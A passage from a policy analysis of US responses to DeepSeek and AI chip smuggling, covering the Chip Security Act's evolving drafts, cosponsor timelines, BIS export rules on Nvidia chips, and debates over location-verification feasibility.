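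The better argument for item 8 is the overall scale of chip smuggling. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) concluded that smuggling was probably large enough to undermine the controls significantly. If so, there is good reason to want location checks, whatever chips DeepSeek used for V3.

### The letter to Nvidia and the reaction

On the day of the report, Moolenaar and Krishnamoorthi also wrote to Nvidia. They argued that DeepSeek's success suggested that "loopholes or indirect channels may still exist" in the controls, according to the law firm Mintz (2025). The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, noted that they based the inquiry partly on a Reuters report about the arrests in Singapore (FDD, 2025).

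They gave Nvidia until 30 April to hand over:

- a list of customers in 11 Asian countries that had bought more than 499 AI chips since 2020, with particular attention to Malaysia and Singapore and to the companies that ended up using the chips;
- its communications with DeepSeek;
- any contracts with Chinese organisations under American restrictions.

The customer list was a one-time version of item 6. Because of its threshold, five customers that bought 499 chips each could together have supplied more chips than DeepSeek used to train V3 without appearing on the list.

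Nvidia replied that it followed the government's directions "to the letter", according to a Bloomberg story in Claims Journal (2025). It said that products billed to Singapore went to other places, including the United States and Taiwan, "not to China". Nvidia was describing where it sends its products, but the committee also wanted to know where customers sent them afterwards. Nvidia had said publicly that it couldn't track its chips after a sale. Location verification was meant to make that tracking possible.

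Nvidia gave the committee documents about its work with DeepSeek. In his January 2026 letter, Moolenaar used them to describe technical help with V3 and a proposal to package DeepSeek's models for Nvidia's business customers, but he did not report any diverted sales.

DeepSeek and the Chinese embassy didn't immediately respond to Bloomberg's requests for comment on the report. Julia Stoyanovich, who had testified on 8 April, objected to treating data collection as a Chinese problem. According to Tech Policy Press, she said American AI companies also take in people's data without explaining how they use it. The same article quoted a CSIS warning from March that it would be "a great mistake" to attribute DeepSeek's achievements to theft and propaganda. Only part of the committee's report is open to that criticism. Its third finding calls DeepSeek's model an imitation, but its second recommendation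 treats DeepSeek as a warning that China can still innovate rapidly.

Item 8 got little attention at first. Bloomberg's story mentioned the proposals for wider export controls and a ban on federal purchases, and the Tech Policy Press article highlighted the funding for BIS and the rewards for whistleblowers. Neither mentioned location verification, which Moolenaar planned to discuss with members of both chambers in the first week of May.

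## The Chip Security Act and its sponsors

Tom Cotton, the Arkansas Republican who chairs the Senate Intelligence Committee, introduced the Chip Security Act on 8 May 2025. The bill would require the location checks that the House China committee had recommended three weeks earlier. Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced a companion bill in the House a week after Cotton's. The U.S. House's *Chip Security Act* (2025) lists seven original cosponsors: Bill Foster, John Moolenaar, Raja Krishnamoorthi, Rick Crawford, Ted Lieu, Darin LaHood and Josh Gottheimer. Including Huizenga, the House bill had four sponsors from each party.

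Foster had told Reuters on 5 May that he planned to introduce a bill, and ten days later he still described himself as leading the effort. But having Huizenga, a Republican, as sponsor gave the bill a better chance, because his party controlled the House and he sits on the Foreign Affairs Committee, which had to take up the bill first.

### What the bill required

Cotton's text, the U.S. Senate's *Chip Security Act* (2025), had four main parts:

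- Within 180 days of the bill becoming law, the commerce secretary would have to require location verification on advanced AI chips, and on computers containing them, before anyone exported them or passed them to a new user abroad.
- By the same deadline, companies with permission to export would have to tell BIS promptly if they had credible information that a chip was in the wrong place, had gone to the wrong user or showed signs of tampering.
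- Within a year, the Commerce and Defense departments would study further security mechanisms. If the commerce secretary found any of them appropriate, exported chips would need them within two years of the end of the study.
- The secretary could check where exported chips were and who owned them, and keep a record of each chip's location and user.

The record is essentially the chip registry that Fist and Grunewald proposed in 2023. The bill let the secretary choose how to verify location, but only from techniques that were "feasible and appropriate" on the day it became law. That limit would have protected companies from a demand for hardware that nobody had yet designed.

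Cotton's requirement was much broader than the House China committee's proposal. The committee wanted location checks as a condition of export licences for countries with a high risk of diversion. Cotton's requirement covered every foreign country, so chips for Canada would need the feature just as chips for Malaysia would. It also applied whether or not an export needed a licence, so it would have covered small orders that were exempt from licensing. It would have applied to chips already abroad only if they changed hands.

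Foster told Reuters that his bill would also stop chips from starting up unless they were properly licensed, though he admitted that this would be harder to build than location verification. Under the Chip Security Act, the two departments would only study the idea, examining "methods to modify the functionality" of illicitly acquired chips. Chip companies had some reason to worry about the study because it could lead to a requirement.

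CNAS had proposed easier export approvals in return for location checks. The House China committee dropped that bargain, but Cotton also partly revived it. His bill expressed the hope that better security would allow "streamlined and larger shipments" to more countries, and directed the secretary to recommend ways to loosen the controls for chips that met the new standards. Companies would have to comply with no guarantee that the recommendations would be adopted.

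### How the text changed

By 15 July 2025 a U.S. House draft of the *Chip Security Act* (2025) had rewritten much of the bill. It doubled the deadline to one year and defined the acceptable mechanisms much more loosely. They could include:

- periodic audits or inventories at the buyer's site;
- periodic certificates from an American company, or its subsidiary, that all the chips were accounted for;
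- signals between the chip and a trusted landmark server;
- anything else that the secretary thought could establish a chip's location with significant confidence.

The draft also changed the requirement from chips being "outfitted with" a mechanism to their being "secured by" one. Under the new wording, an auditor can secure a chip by inspecting it, without anyone adding a function to it.

The case of the smuggler who moved 2,400 chips from Malaysia to China after an inspection shows the risk of this flexibility. Cotton's text would have required the chips to have a way to verify their location after the visit. The July draft would let Commerce accept periodic audits instead, a kind of check the smuggler had already evaded.

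The certificates are easier to defend. A company could use them only if it kept continuous and secure control of the chips, so a shell company couldn't certify itself. An American cloud provider could do so for chips in its own data centre in Frankfurt or Tokyo. It already knows where those chips are, so there is little to gain by making it prove this to a landmark server every week.

The July draft removed the study of ways to modify smuggled chips. It added that nothing in the bill directed the secretary to require hardware for location checks or a kill switch, which would disable a chip remotely. It also let the secretary waive the bill's requirements if foreign chips were undercutting them, but only after trying to bring those chips under American rules.

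Huizenga carried most of these changes into a proposal for that year's defence authorisation bill. The August draft, the U.S. House's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8* (2025), was unfinished. It gave the secretary two years to study improvements but required the results after one. The clause about records still had a question in brackets next to it: "What is the record that is required to be maintained?"

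The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved another version in March 2026. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes its central requirement, "reliable verification of whether the product has been illegally diverted to destinations of concern". The mechanism now had to establish whether a chip had gone to a forbidden country, but no longer had to establish where it was.

The new wording suits delay checks, because a quick reply can prove that a chip isn't in China but can't distinguish well between two buildings in Malaysia. The change loses little information, although an investigator might still want to know that a chip had moved from Malaysia to Vietnam before it moved again.

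Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, objected that the audits were only "periodic". Predictable inspections give the owner time to prepare, so visits should be random or at very short notice. The objection is sound, and Fist and Grunewald had built their 2023 proposal around random samples for a similar reason. The wording does not prevent Commerce from ordering surprise visits, but it does not require them.

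The Congressional Budget Office (CBO, 2026) also expected the looser bill to have a negligible effect on the federal budget and to cost private companies less than the legal threshold for a major mandate. It said the required mechanisms could include audits, legal attestations or location trackers. Because the bill allows that much choice, the low estimate doesn't show that requiring trackers alone would be inexpensive.

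Huizenga made the largest concession in June 2026, in a new amendment to the defence bill. The U.S. House's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) would require the secretary to start assessing possible mechanisms on the day of enactment, report to Congress within 210 days, propose rules within 270 days and finish them within a year. The rules would apply only "to the extent consistent with" the secretary's own recommendations, which must be technically feasible, cost-effective and good for American technology leadership.

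| Provision | Cotton's bill, May 2025 | House draft, July 2025 | Defence-bill amendment, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline | 180 days | One year | One year, after an assessment |
| What the mechanism verifies | Location | Location | Whether the chip went illegally to a destination of concern |
| Audits and certificates | Not mentioned | Allowed | Allowed |
| Reports of diversion | Compulsory | Compulsory | Commerce may require them |
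| Further mechanisms | Compulsory if the secretary finds them appropriate | Compulsory if the secretary finds them appropriate | Secretary may require them |
| Disabling smuggled chips | To be studied | No kill switch required | No kill switch required |
| Waiver | None | Yes, with 7 days' notice to Congress | Yes, with 30 days' notice to Congress |

A few provisions became stronger. Cotton's bill let the secretary demand information for the chip record only from companies with permission to export. The June amendment extends this to anyone involved in designing, making, selling, distributing or guarding the chips, which would include the resellers that smugglers often use. If the secretary makes reporting compulsory, companies might also have to report any chip whose mechanism fails to confirm that it is outside a forbidden country, instead of waiting until someone has credible information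 about a diversion.

The bill still lost its main guarantee. Cotton's version would have required every exported AI chip to have a way to verify its location within six months. Under the June amendment, the secretary could require much the same thing within a year, or could instead recommend audits and certificates that involve no change to the chips.

### What the sponsors said about DeepSeek

Neither Senator Tom Cotton's bill nor his office's press release announcing it, *Cotton Introduces Bill to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Chips to America’s Adversaries* (2025), mentions DeepSeek. In the press release, Cotton named "Communist China" as the adversary but spoke mostly about trade. He wanted to expand access to American technology without compromising security, and to improve the U.S. position in the global market.

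This emphasis also fits the Trump administration's move that month to replace the AI Diffusion Rule, which had capped chip sales to most countries. AI Frontiers pointed out the move when the bill appeared. Anyone who wanted to lift the caps needed another way to address diversion, and location checks were available. This could plausibly explain Cotton's timing without R1, though his release doesn't mention the rule either.

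The House sponsors mentioned DeepSeek only near the end of their announcement. *Krishnamoorthi, Foster, Huizenga, Moolenaar Introduce Bill to Stop Smuggling* (2025), from the House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, presents the bill as a response to reports that smuggled chips were powering state-controlled AI projects in China. None of the four sponsors quoted in it named DeepSeek. The company appears after the summary of the bill, in a sentence noting that the China committee's recent report on DeepSeek had highlighted the issue. In his own announcement, LaHood directly cited DeepSeek as a reason for the bill.

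Foster, who had the most developed ideas about tracking chips, based his case on smuggling, telling Reuters that there were credible reports of it on a large scale, some of them not public. He worried that the Chinese military would use large arrays of chips to design weapons or work on AI as capable as people. Reuters itself made the connection to DeepSeek, writing that the company's emergence had given chip smuggling "new urgency" and citing SemiAnalysis for the claim that DeepSeek had used prohibited chips.

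DeepSeek influenced the sponsors to different degrees. It influenced Moolenaar and Krishnamoorthi the most. They first took up location checks in their report on the company and backed a bill a month later. LaHood and Gottheimer had led the effort to ban DeepSeek from government devices. DeepSeek at least prompted these four, half of the House group, to take up export enforcement. Foster would probably have introduced a bill anyway, and no public evidence connects Cotton's decision to DeepSeek.

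### Who signed on, and when

The Chip Security Act gained cosponsors more slowly than the ban on DeepSeek on government devices, which suggests that alarm about DeepSeek did not carry over directly to the chip bill. The device ban had 17 cosponsors on its first day. According to PolicyRisk's *Chip Security Act*, a page that tracks the House bill, the chip bill did not pass that number until 22 August 2025. PolicyRisk also reports that the Senate bill gained its tenth cosponsor on 26 February 2026. It had 21 by late May.

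| Date | House cosponsors | Senate cosponsors | Other events since the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 May 2025 | 7 | 0 | The China committee's DeepSeek report (April); end of the AI Diffusion Rule (May) |
| End of June 2025 | 9 | 3 | |
| End of September 2025 | 25 | 4 | H20 sales to China allowed again; White House AI plan favours exploring location checks (both July) |
| End of December 2025 | 32 | 8 | Trump allows H200 sales; first report of smuggled Blackwells at DeepSeek (both December) |
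| Early March 2026 | 33 | 10 | An official tells Reuters that DeepSeek used Blackwells (23 February) |
| Late May 2026 | 36 | 21 | House committee approves the bill (March); the Super Micro smuggling case |

The totals exclude the sponsors, Huizenga and Cotton. A separate count supports PolicyRisk's dates. In *Smuggling Case Shows Urgent Need for Bipartisan Chip Security Act*, the House Select Committee on China reported that the bill had 30 cosponsors, the number PolicyRisk shows between 7 November and 16 December 2025.

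Only two more House members signed on to the bill in the eight weeks after Huizenga introduced it, but fourteen did in the eight weeks from 14 July. By then the crash in Nvidia's shares was nearly six months old, and several newer events could explain the increase. The government had just decided to let Nvidia sell the H20 to China again, which annoyed members who wanted tighter controls. In its AI Action Plan, the White House endorsed exploring location checks, which made the bill safer for Republicans to support. The July draft also softened the bill's text, and some members may have been waiting for that.

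The dates can't show which of these explanations is right, and they may not show when each member decided to support the bill. After the bill's introduction, House members joined as cosponsors on 13 days in 2025. On seven of those days, exactly one Republican and one Democrat joined, which suggests that the sponsors were adding names in pairs. For example, a Democrat who was ready in July may have waited until September for a Republican to join. The pattern stopped in 2026, when all four new House cosponsors were Republicans.

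The most telling cases in the Senate are Josh Hawley and Elizabeth Warren, whose delay in signing Cotton's bill suggests that DeepSeek alone did not persuade them to back location checks. On 3 February 2025 they called DeepSeek an export control failure and partly blamed smuggling. Cotton's bill was introduced in May, but Hawley didn't sign it until 17 December, and Warren waited until 12 February 2026.

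Hawley signed on nine days after Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China. That decision is more likely than V3 or R1 to have prompted him, but the timing also fits The Information's report earlier that month that DeepSeek was using smuggled Blackwells. None of the five senators who asked Lutnick about DeepSeek in January 2025 (Cantwell, Curtis, Schmitt, Budd and Moran) is among the first ten cosponsors.

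The sponsors who signed on soonest after news about DeepSeek were Representative Andy Barr, on February 25, 2026, and Senator Kevin Cramer, on February 26. On February 23, an official had told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained a model on Blackwell chips. Huizenga also held a hearing on enforcement that month. Two signatures in one week are weak evidence that the news influenced sponsors, and any influence would have come from DeepSeek's later conduct rather than the models that alarmed Congress in 2025.

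The dates of the signatures are more useful for ruling causes out than for establishing them. The original sponsors signed in May 2025, so the H20 decision that July can't have prompted them, and Warren signed eleven days before the February claim about Blackwells. DeepSeek's first models came before every signature on the list, so the dates can't rule them out as a cause. But most members signed long after the shock, when they had other reasons to act. The lack of signatures from February to April 2025 isn't evidence either way, because there was no bill to sign.

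### The whistleblower bill

Senators Mike Rounds and Mark Warner took a different approach with the U.S. Senate's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act* (2025), which would pay people who report export violations. They introduced it on 10 April 2025, four weeks before Cotton's bill and six days before the House China committee recommended rewards for whistleblowers. The committee's report therefore can't have prompted the bill, though the crash in January could have.

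Both bills went to the Senate Banking Committee. The Senate passed the whistleblower bill unanimously in May 2026, while Cotton's bill was still collecting cosponsors. Tim Scott, the committee's chair, first signalled support for a slate of bills to restrict chip sales to China in December 2026, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

A reward scheme would meet less resistance because Nvidia wouldn't have to change its chips or explain a tracking feature to foreign customers. An informer can also report chips that left the United States years ago, which Cotton's bill would cover only if they changed hands. But the scheme depends on someone who knows about the smuggling being willing to report it, which is unlikely at a shell company with two employees who are both involved.

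The comparison suggests that the Chip Security Act moved slowly because senators disagreed over whether location checks would work and how they would affect American sales, not because they doubted that smuggling was a problem.

### Would foreign buyers trust a tracked chip?

Nvidia worried that customers abroad would stop trusting its products. In the summer of 2025, Chinese authorities questioned the security of Nvidia's chips, apparently prompted by the American proposals to track them. Transformer reported that Nvidia responded that its chips contained no kill switches or backdoors and that both were bad ideas. A backdoor is a hidden way into a system, and a hacker who found one could use it as easily as a government could.

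Transformer noted that delay checks need neither feature. They show roughly how far away a chip is, but they don't reveal what it is computing and can't switch it off. The objection to location verification is therefore weak on that point.

But the fear of kill switches had some basis. Cotton's original bill ordered a study of ways to alter how smuggled chips work and could have led to a requirement, and Foster wanted chips that wouldn't start without a licence. The July draft disclaimed any such mandate, which should have satisfied Nvidia about this bill, but it can't bind a later Congress. In November 2026 Foster said he would propose operating licences for advanced GPUs in the new year, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). That remark would support a foreign buyer's suspicion that location checks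 are a first step towards remote control.

A broader version of the argument is that location checks could undermine the Trump administration's goal of having the world build its AI on American chips. If foreign governments distrust chips that report their location to Washington, they may buy from Huawei instead, and the United States would lose both the sale and the ability to track the chips. Transformer pointed out that Huawei was still far behind in quality and scale, so most buyers would give up a lot to avoid a location check. The risk grows as Chinese chips improve, and the June 2026 amendment addresses it with annual reviews of foreign competition and a waiver.

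The trust argument is also weaker for some buyers. A cloud company in Malaysia that wants 10,000 Blackwells might gladly accept a location check to avoid a long wait for a licence, or being refused one. If the bargain had kept its guarantee of faster approvals, companies could have sold the feature to customers as a benefit. Under Cotton's bill and its successors, faster approvals would only be considered.

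None of the changes persuaded Beijing. In July 2026, when lawmakers moved to put the Chip Security Act and two other measures into the defence bill, it denounced them as a threat to global supply chains, according to Chow's *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (2026). Its hostility is hard to interpret, because China would object both to a measure that damaged its companies' access to smuggled chips and to one that merely embarrassed it.

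Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment raised a different doubt, telling Transformer that location checks make sense only while the American government wants to keep chips from China. In 2025 the government was starting to allow more sales, which meant fewer chips would need flagging. Full Blackwells remained off limits, however, so the checks could still have helped detect any that reached China.

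### Is location verification feasible?

The Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), which represents Nvidia and other chip companies, questioned whether the checks would work. In July 2025 it joined other trade groups in a letter to the House Foreign Affairs Committee that called the tracking requirements "burdensome" and asked for a thorough review of technical feasibility before any legislation. In March 2026 it described the mandates as "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", Newsroom America reports.

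Huizenga's June amendment gave the industry much of the review it had asked for. But the review would take place after the bill became law and end with a deadline for rules, whereas a review before legislation could go on indefinitely.

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill, considered the trade groups' position circular. The trade groups argued that the technology must be "validated at a global deployment scale" before the law took effect, but they opposed the law that would get it deployed. The Action Fund also quoted Nvidia's statement that software-based location verification was "technically feasible to develop". The trade groups' position isn't entirely circular, because companies could test the feature on some of their chips without a law, as IAPS had suggested in 2024.

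People make four distinct claims about feasibility. One is that the method works on existing chips. Researchers have demonstrated it on H100 servers rented from Google, and the secret key it needs is already in the hardware.

Another is that companies could deploy it everywhere in time. A software update doesn't require a new chip design, so it avoids the two or three years that some critics of the 180-day deadline said major design changes take. Transformer reported that IAPS thought the update might take as little as six months, almost exactly the time Cotton allowed. A deadline shouldn't depend on the optimistic estimate, so extending it to a year was reasonable.

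The claim that the system would be affordable is easier to accept. Transformer cites an IAPS estimate that a worldwide system would need 100 to 500 new landmark servers at about $25,000 each a year, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. That is well above what Brass and Aarne estimated in 2024, which was under $1 million for several years. But even $12.5 million is less than 0.1 per cent of the $17 billion in revenue that Nvidia received from China alone in its 2025 fiscal year.

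The most doubtful claim is that the location checks would withstand people trying to defeat them. A prototype run by cooperative researchers can't establish this. A well-funded attacker might still extract a chip's key, and a smuggler can disconnect the chips. These weaknesses don't make the checks infeasible, but they are a reason to combine them with inspections, which the later drafts allow.

Foster said that Nvidia's engineers had never shared the SIA's doubts. In a November 2026 interview with *MIT Technology Review*, summarised by Newsroom America, he recalled their reaction in technical discussions as "yeah, of course we can do this". They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond when the magazine asked it to confirm the account. As a cosponsor, Foster also had an interest in the answer. Still, he has designed chips himself, so he is less likely than most members to have misunderstood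 the engineers, and the remark is consistent with the public statement the advocacy group quoted.

The software Nvidia built is better evidence than anyone's memory of what its engineers said. Reuters' *Nvidia Develops Location Verification Tech for AI Chips* (2025) reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had privately demonstrated software that could indicate which country its chips were in. The software used security features already present in the GPUs, and customers could choose whether to install it. Nvidia called the product Fleet Intelligence and promoted it as a way to manage large numbers of chips, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia develops location tracking for AI chips*. Cotton had introduced his bill, which set a six-month deadline, seven months before the Reuters report.

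An optional tool doesn't do much against smuggling, since smugglers won't install it. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that cloud companies outside the United States that rent out its GPUs would have to use Fleet Intelligence. Nvidia said it wanted "to help combat the complex issue of possible smuggling and diversion", as quoted by Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*. The software already covered more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs, and its records feed BIS audits, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*. With the software in use on that scale, it is difficult to call the technology untested.

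DeepSeek had little to do with Nvidia's change of course. Nvidia made the announcement the day before its chief executive, Jensen Huang, faced House investigators over its sales to Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. In 2025 Huang had said there was no evidence that any AI chips had been diverted. On 3 December 2026 he told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia's chips, according to Mollman (2026), in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*.

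Nvidia's new rule is narrower than the bill Cotton introduced. It would apply to a foreign cloud company like Megaspeed, but Nvidia announced no such condition for companies that buy servers for their own use, as the defendants in Singapore allegedly pretended to do. Nvidia could also withdraw the rule at any time.

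## What the Commerce Department and the White House did

Nvidia voluntarily decided to require foreign cloud companies to use its location software. BIS could have ordered something similar without waiting for Congress, because it writes the export rules and can attach conditions to the licences it grants. The Trump administration used these powers often in 2025 and 2026, mostly to decide which chips Chinese companies could buy, and it changed its mind more than once.

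### The H20 licence of April 2025

On 9 April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China. Nvidia made this public on 15 April, the day before the House China committee published its report on DeepSeek. The requirement also covered any chip with memory or links as fast as the H20's, which the 2023 limits on processing power had not restricted. It was the Trump administration's first new restriction on AI chips, according to Mintz's *House Select Committee Publishes Report on DeepSeek*.

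Nvidia told investors that the government was requiring a licence for the H20 because Chinese buyers might use the chips in a supercomputer or divert them to one. BIS had been restricting exports for Chinese supercomputers since October 2022, so that concern did not originate with DeepSeek, though DeepSeek may have influenced the decision. Two days after Nvidia's shares crashed, Bloomberg reported that Trump officials were discussing limits on the H20, and Reuters reported that such talks went back to the Biden administration. Moolenaar, Krishnamoorthi, Warren and Hawley then all asked for a control on the H20 in letters about DeepSeek. DeepSeek probably led officials to give an existing proposal higher priority. The licence requirement came ten weeks after the crash, and no other executive decision on chips is more likely to have been a response to DeepSeek.

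### The end of the AI Diffusion Rule

On 13 May 2025 BIS announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, two days before companies had to start complying. It argued that the rule would have stifled American innovation, burdened companies with paperwork and offended dozens of countries by putting them in a second tier. The announcement followed protests from industry and American allies, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Warren and Hawley had asked Lutnick to strengthen the rule because of DeepSeek.

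BIS published three pieces of guidance the same day. One warned companies that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips could break American export rules. Another told exporters and cloud companies they might need a licence if they knew their chips would train AI models for Chinese weapons or military intelligence. The third listed warning signs of diversion, such as a buyer with no record of ordering advanced chips before October 2022 or a data centre that couldn't show it had the power and cooling to run them.

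Those signs might have exposed the Malaysian shell company that bought 2,400 chips and sent them to China. But such guidance only explains how BIS interprets existing rules, and it doesn't help sellers track chips after shipping them.

The AI Diffusion Rule had given companies an incentive to install location checks by tying one kind of advance approval to them. Companies lost that incentive when BIS stopped enforcing the rule, five days after Cotton introduced a bill to make the checks compulsory.

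BIS promised a replacement but still had not issued one fourteen months later. Warren complained about the delay in a letter to BIS head Jeffrey Kessler, published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026).

### What the AI Action Plan said about location

In July 2025 the White House published *America's AI Action Plan*, a list of recommendations to federal agencies. To help enforce the chip controls, the plan recommended that the Commerce Department, the White House science office and the National Security Council work with industry to "explore leveraging new and existing location verification features on advanced AI compute" to make sure that chips were not in countries of concern.

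This was the administration's first public support for the idea. The recommendation's verb was weak enough that the agencies could satisfy it by talking to Nvidia. The passage set no deadline, did not tell BIS to write a rule, and did not ask Congress for a law. Its stated aim was to show that chips are outside certain countries, and the Chip Security Act adopted the same aim in March 2026.

The plan also recommended more monitoring in countries where diversion was likely and BIS had no officer. These recommendations don't mention DeepSeek, and CNAS had proposed nearly the same thing the previous December. Michael Kratsios, who runs the science office, told Bloomberg in August that officials were discussing software or physical changes to chips to make them easier to locate.

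DeepSeek had a clearer effect on another part of the Commerce Department. Under the plan, the department's centre for testing AI models had to check Chinese models for Communist Party slant. In September 2025 the centre published an evaluation that found DeepSeek's models behind American ones in performance and security. Like the bans on government devices, this work concerned the risk of using DeepSeek's software, not the company's chips.

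### The H20 returns

The restriction on the H20 lasted about three months in practice. On 14 July 2025 Nvidia announced that the government had promised to grant licences for it. Lutnick explained that the H20 was only Nvidia's fourth-best chip and that he wanted Chinese developers to become "addicted" to American technology. He also described the licences as part of a trade deal under which China would resume its exports of rare-earth magnets. In August Trump confirmed that Nvidia would give the government 15 per cent of its revenue from these sales.

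One argument for selling Nvidia chips to China is that it keeps Chinese developers dependent on them. Developers write AI programs for a particular company's chips and software, and moving them to another company's takes months of work. If Chinese companies can't buy from Nvidia, they have to buy from Huawei, which gains their money and many engineers to find and fix faults in its software. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser at the time, warned against handing Huawei the whole Chinese market. On this view, selling China a weaker Nvidia chip does the United States little harm and keeps Chinese developers using Nvidia's products.

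Critics answer that Huawei can't make enough chips to meet Chinese demand, so Nvidia's sales add to China's supply instead of replacing Huawei's chips. They also doubt that the dependence would last, because the Chinese government wants its companies to switch to Chinese chips regardless of what Washington does. Dependence is only useful to a government that is prepared to cut off the supply, and by Lutnick's own account, China had just used its magnets to get the supply of H20s restored.

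Later events favoured the critics on the second point. Chinese regulators questioned the H20's security and discouraged companies from buying it, and Nvidia sold only about $50 million worth in the quarter ending in October 2025. DeepSeek's choices support both sides. It apparently created V4 on Blackwells, which suggests that it still preferred American chips for its hardest work, but it let Huawei start preparing to run the finished model several weeks before Nvidia.

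### The H200 and the rule that followed

On 8 December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved customers in China, with 25 per cent of the proceeds going to the US government. The policy did not cover Blackwell chips. Trump said it would support American jobs, and criticised the Biden administration for making companies spend billions on weakened chips that nobody wanted.

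BIS put this into a rule in January 2026. It had generally denied applications to sell such chips to China, under a policy called a presumption of denial. It would now judge them case by case if the chip scored under 21,000 on its measure of processing power and the chip's memory speed was also below a set limit. The H200 scores about 15,800, nearly seven times as much as the H20, which scores 2,368 and which lawmakers had begun asking BIS to block a year earlier. The H100, which the 2022 rule was written to keep out of China, also falls within the new limits.

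The rule required the seller, among other things, to show that American customers had enough chips. It also capped sales to China at half the number sold in the United States and required an independent American laboratory to test the chips before export. The test confirms how powerful a chip is, but not where it goes after export.

Neither the reasons for the decision nor the conditions mention DeepSeek. The company may have benefited, since Reuters reported in January 2026 that China had conditionally allowed it to buy H200s. In a letter that month about Nvidia's work on V3, Moolenaar used DeepSeek to argue for strict enforcement of the conditions.

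Lutnick told senators in April 2026 that Nvidia had not yet sold any H200s to China, according to Roll Call's *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS* (2026). By July BIS had approved about $10 billion in licences, but Kessler told a House committee that only a very small quantity had shipped, according to Legis1, which tracks Congress. So far the policy has produced little dependence and little new computing power for China. The approved licences could still change that. If each chip costs around $30,000, $10 billion would buy more than 300,000, about 160 times as many as DeepSeek used for V3.

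### Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries

A Chinese company can also buy chips through a subsidiary in another country, such as Malaysia. Before 2025 BIS required a licence for such sales. The AI Diffusion Rule merged the older requirements into a single worldwide one, so when BIS stopped enforcing the rule in May 2025, companies could not be sure which requirements still applied.

On 31 May 2026 BIS issued guidance to settle the matter. Any company whose ultimate parent has its headquarters in China needs a licence for advanced chips, wherever the subsidiary is, according to Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026). BIS presented this as confirming a requirement that already existed. Trump officials disagreed among themselves about whether there had been a gap, and some worried that Chinese companies had used it to buy Blackwells. (Tech Times puts the gap at 18 months, but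 only twelve and a half passed between the announcement that BIS wouldn't enforce the Diffusion Rule and the new guidance.)

This is a third possible source of the Blackwell chips behind DeepSeek's V4, besides smuggling and renting abroad. For a year, a Chinese company could perhaps have bought them openly through a foreign subsidiary and argued that it needed no licence. Nobody has published evidence that DeepSeek did this. If any Chinese company did, location checks would have found its chips in Malaysia, where the seller had said they would be.

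Huizenga complained to Kessler in July that the guidance seemed to let Chinese companies keep Blackwells they had already obtained, Legis1 reported. Warren pointed to a second gap, affecting chip factories. BIS had written a rule in January 2025 to stop companies like Huawei from ordering chips from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC through a front company. That rule helps BIS identify suspicious orders, but it relied on the Diffusion Rule to require the licence. Representative Young Kim, a California Republican, raised a similar concern about Chinese companies' overseas units, according to the Office of Rep. Young Kim (2026). Huawei's orders and the careless ending of the Diffusion Rule are enough to explain this part of the agenda without DeepSeek.

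### The November 2026 rule

BIS finally replaced the AI Diffusion Rule in November 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) sets out three changes that bear on requests from early 2025:

- Data centres anywhere need a licence for advanced chips that will provide large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies.
- Exporters need a licence to send such chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS considers the risk of diversion too high. Companies with American parents are exempt if the exporter reports the sale.
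- Data centres, exporters and foreign chip factories must investigate who owns and controls their customers.

The first change covers the kind of use that location checks miss. Morrison Foerster explains that it applies once the chips serving such customers have a combined processing score above 12 million. An H800 scores about the same as an H200, so the threshold is roughly 760 of either chip. The 2,048 chips DeepSeek used for V3 score more than 32 million in total. But the 512 it used for R1 score about 8 million, so a Chinese company could still rent enough chips abroad to repeat that stage of training without triggering the rule. It could also repeat V3's training on 750 rented chips if it took five months instead of two.

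Another exception may be harder to police. The rule exempts systems that recommend videos or products, but the same chips can later train a language model. An inspector would have to find out what the chips were computing, which is much more intrusive than finding out where they are.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's announcement of the rule, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), describes the text as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. Agencies rarely volunteer that someone else wrote their rules. The announcement attributes the change to the growth of cloud computing and does not mention DeepSeek.

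Lawmakers had proposed limits on remote access to AI chips in April 2024, and the Diffusion Rule had included some before DeepSeek released R1.

### BIS's money and staff

Two months after DeepSeek alarmed Congress, the administration cut BIS's budget by $20 million as part of a wider reduction in national security programmes, according to Export Compliance Daily's *House Funding Bill Backs Big Budget Boost for BIS* (2025). But in May 2025 the administration asked Congress to give BIS $303 million for the fiscal year starting that October. This was 77 per cent more than BIS had after the cut and 59 per cent more than Congress had originally given it.

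| Fiscal year | Stage | BIS budget |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Enacted by Congress | $191 million |
| 2025 | After the March cut | $171 million |
| 2026 | Administration's request, and House bill | $303 million |
| 2026 | Senate committee's bill | $211 million |
| 2026 | Enacted by Congress | $235 million |
| 2027 | Administration's request, and House committee's bill | $450 million |

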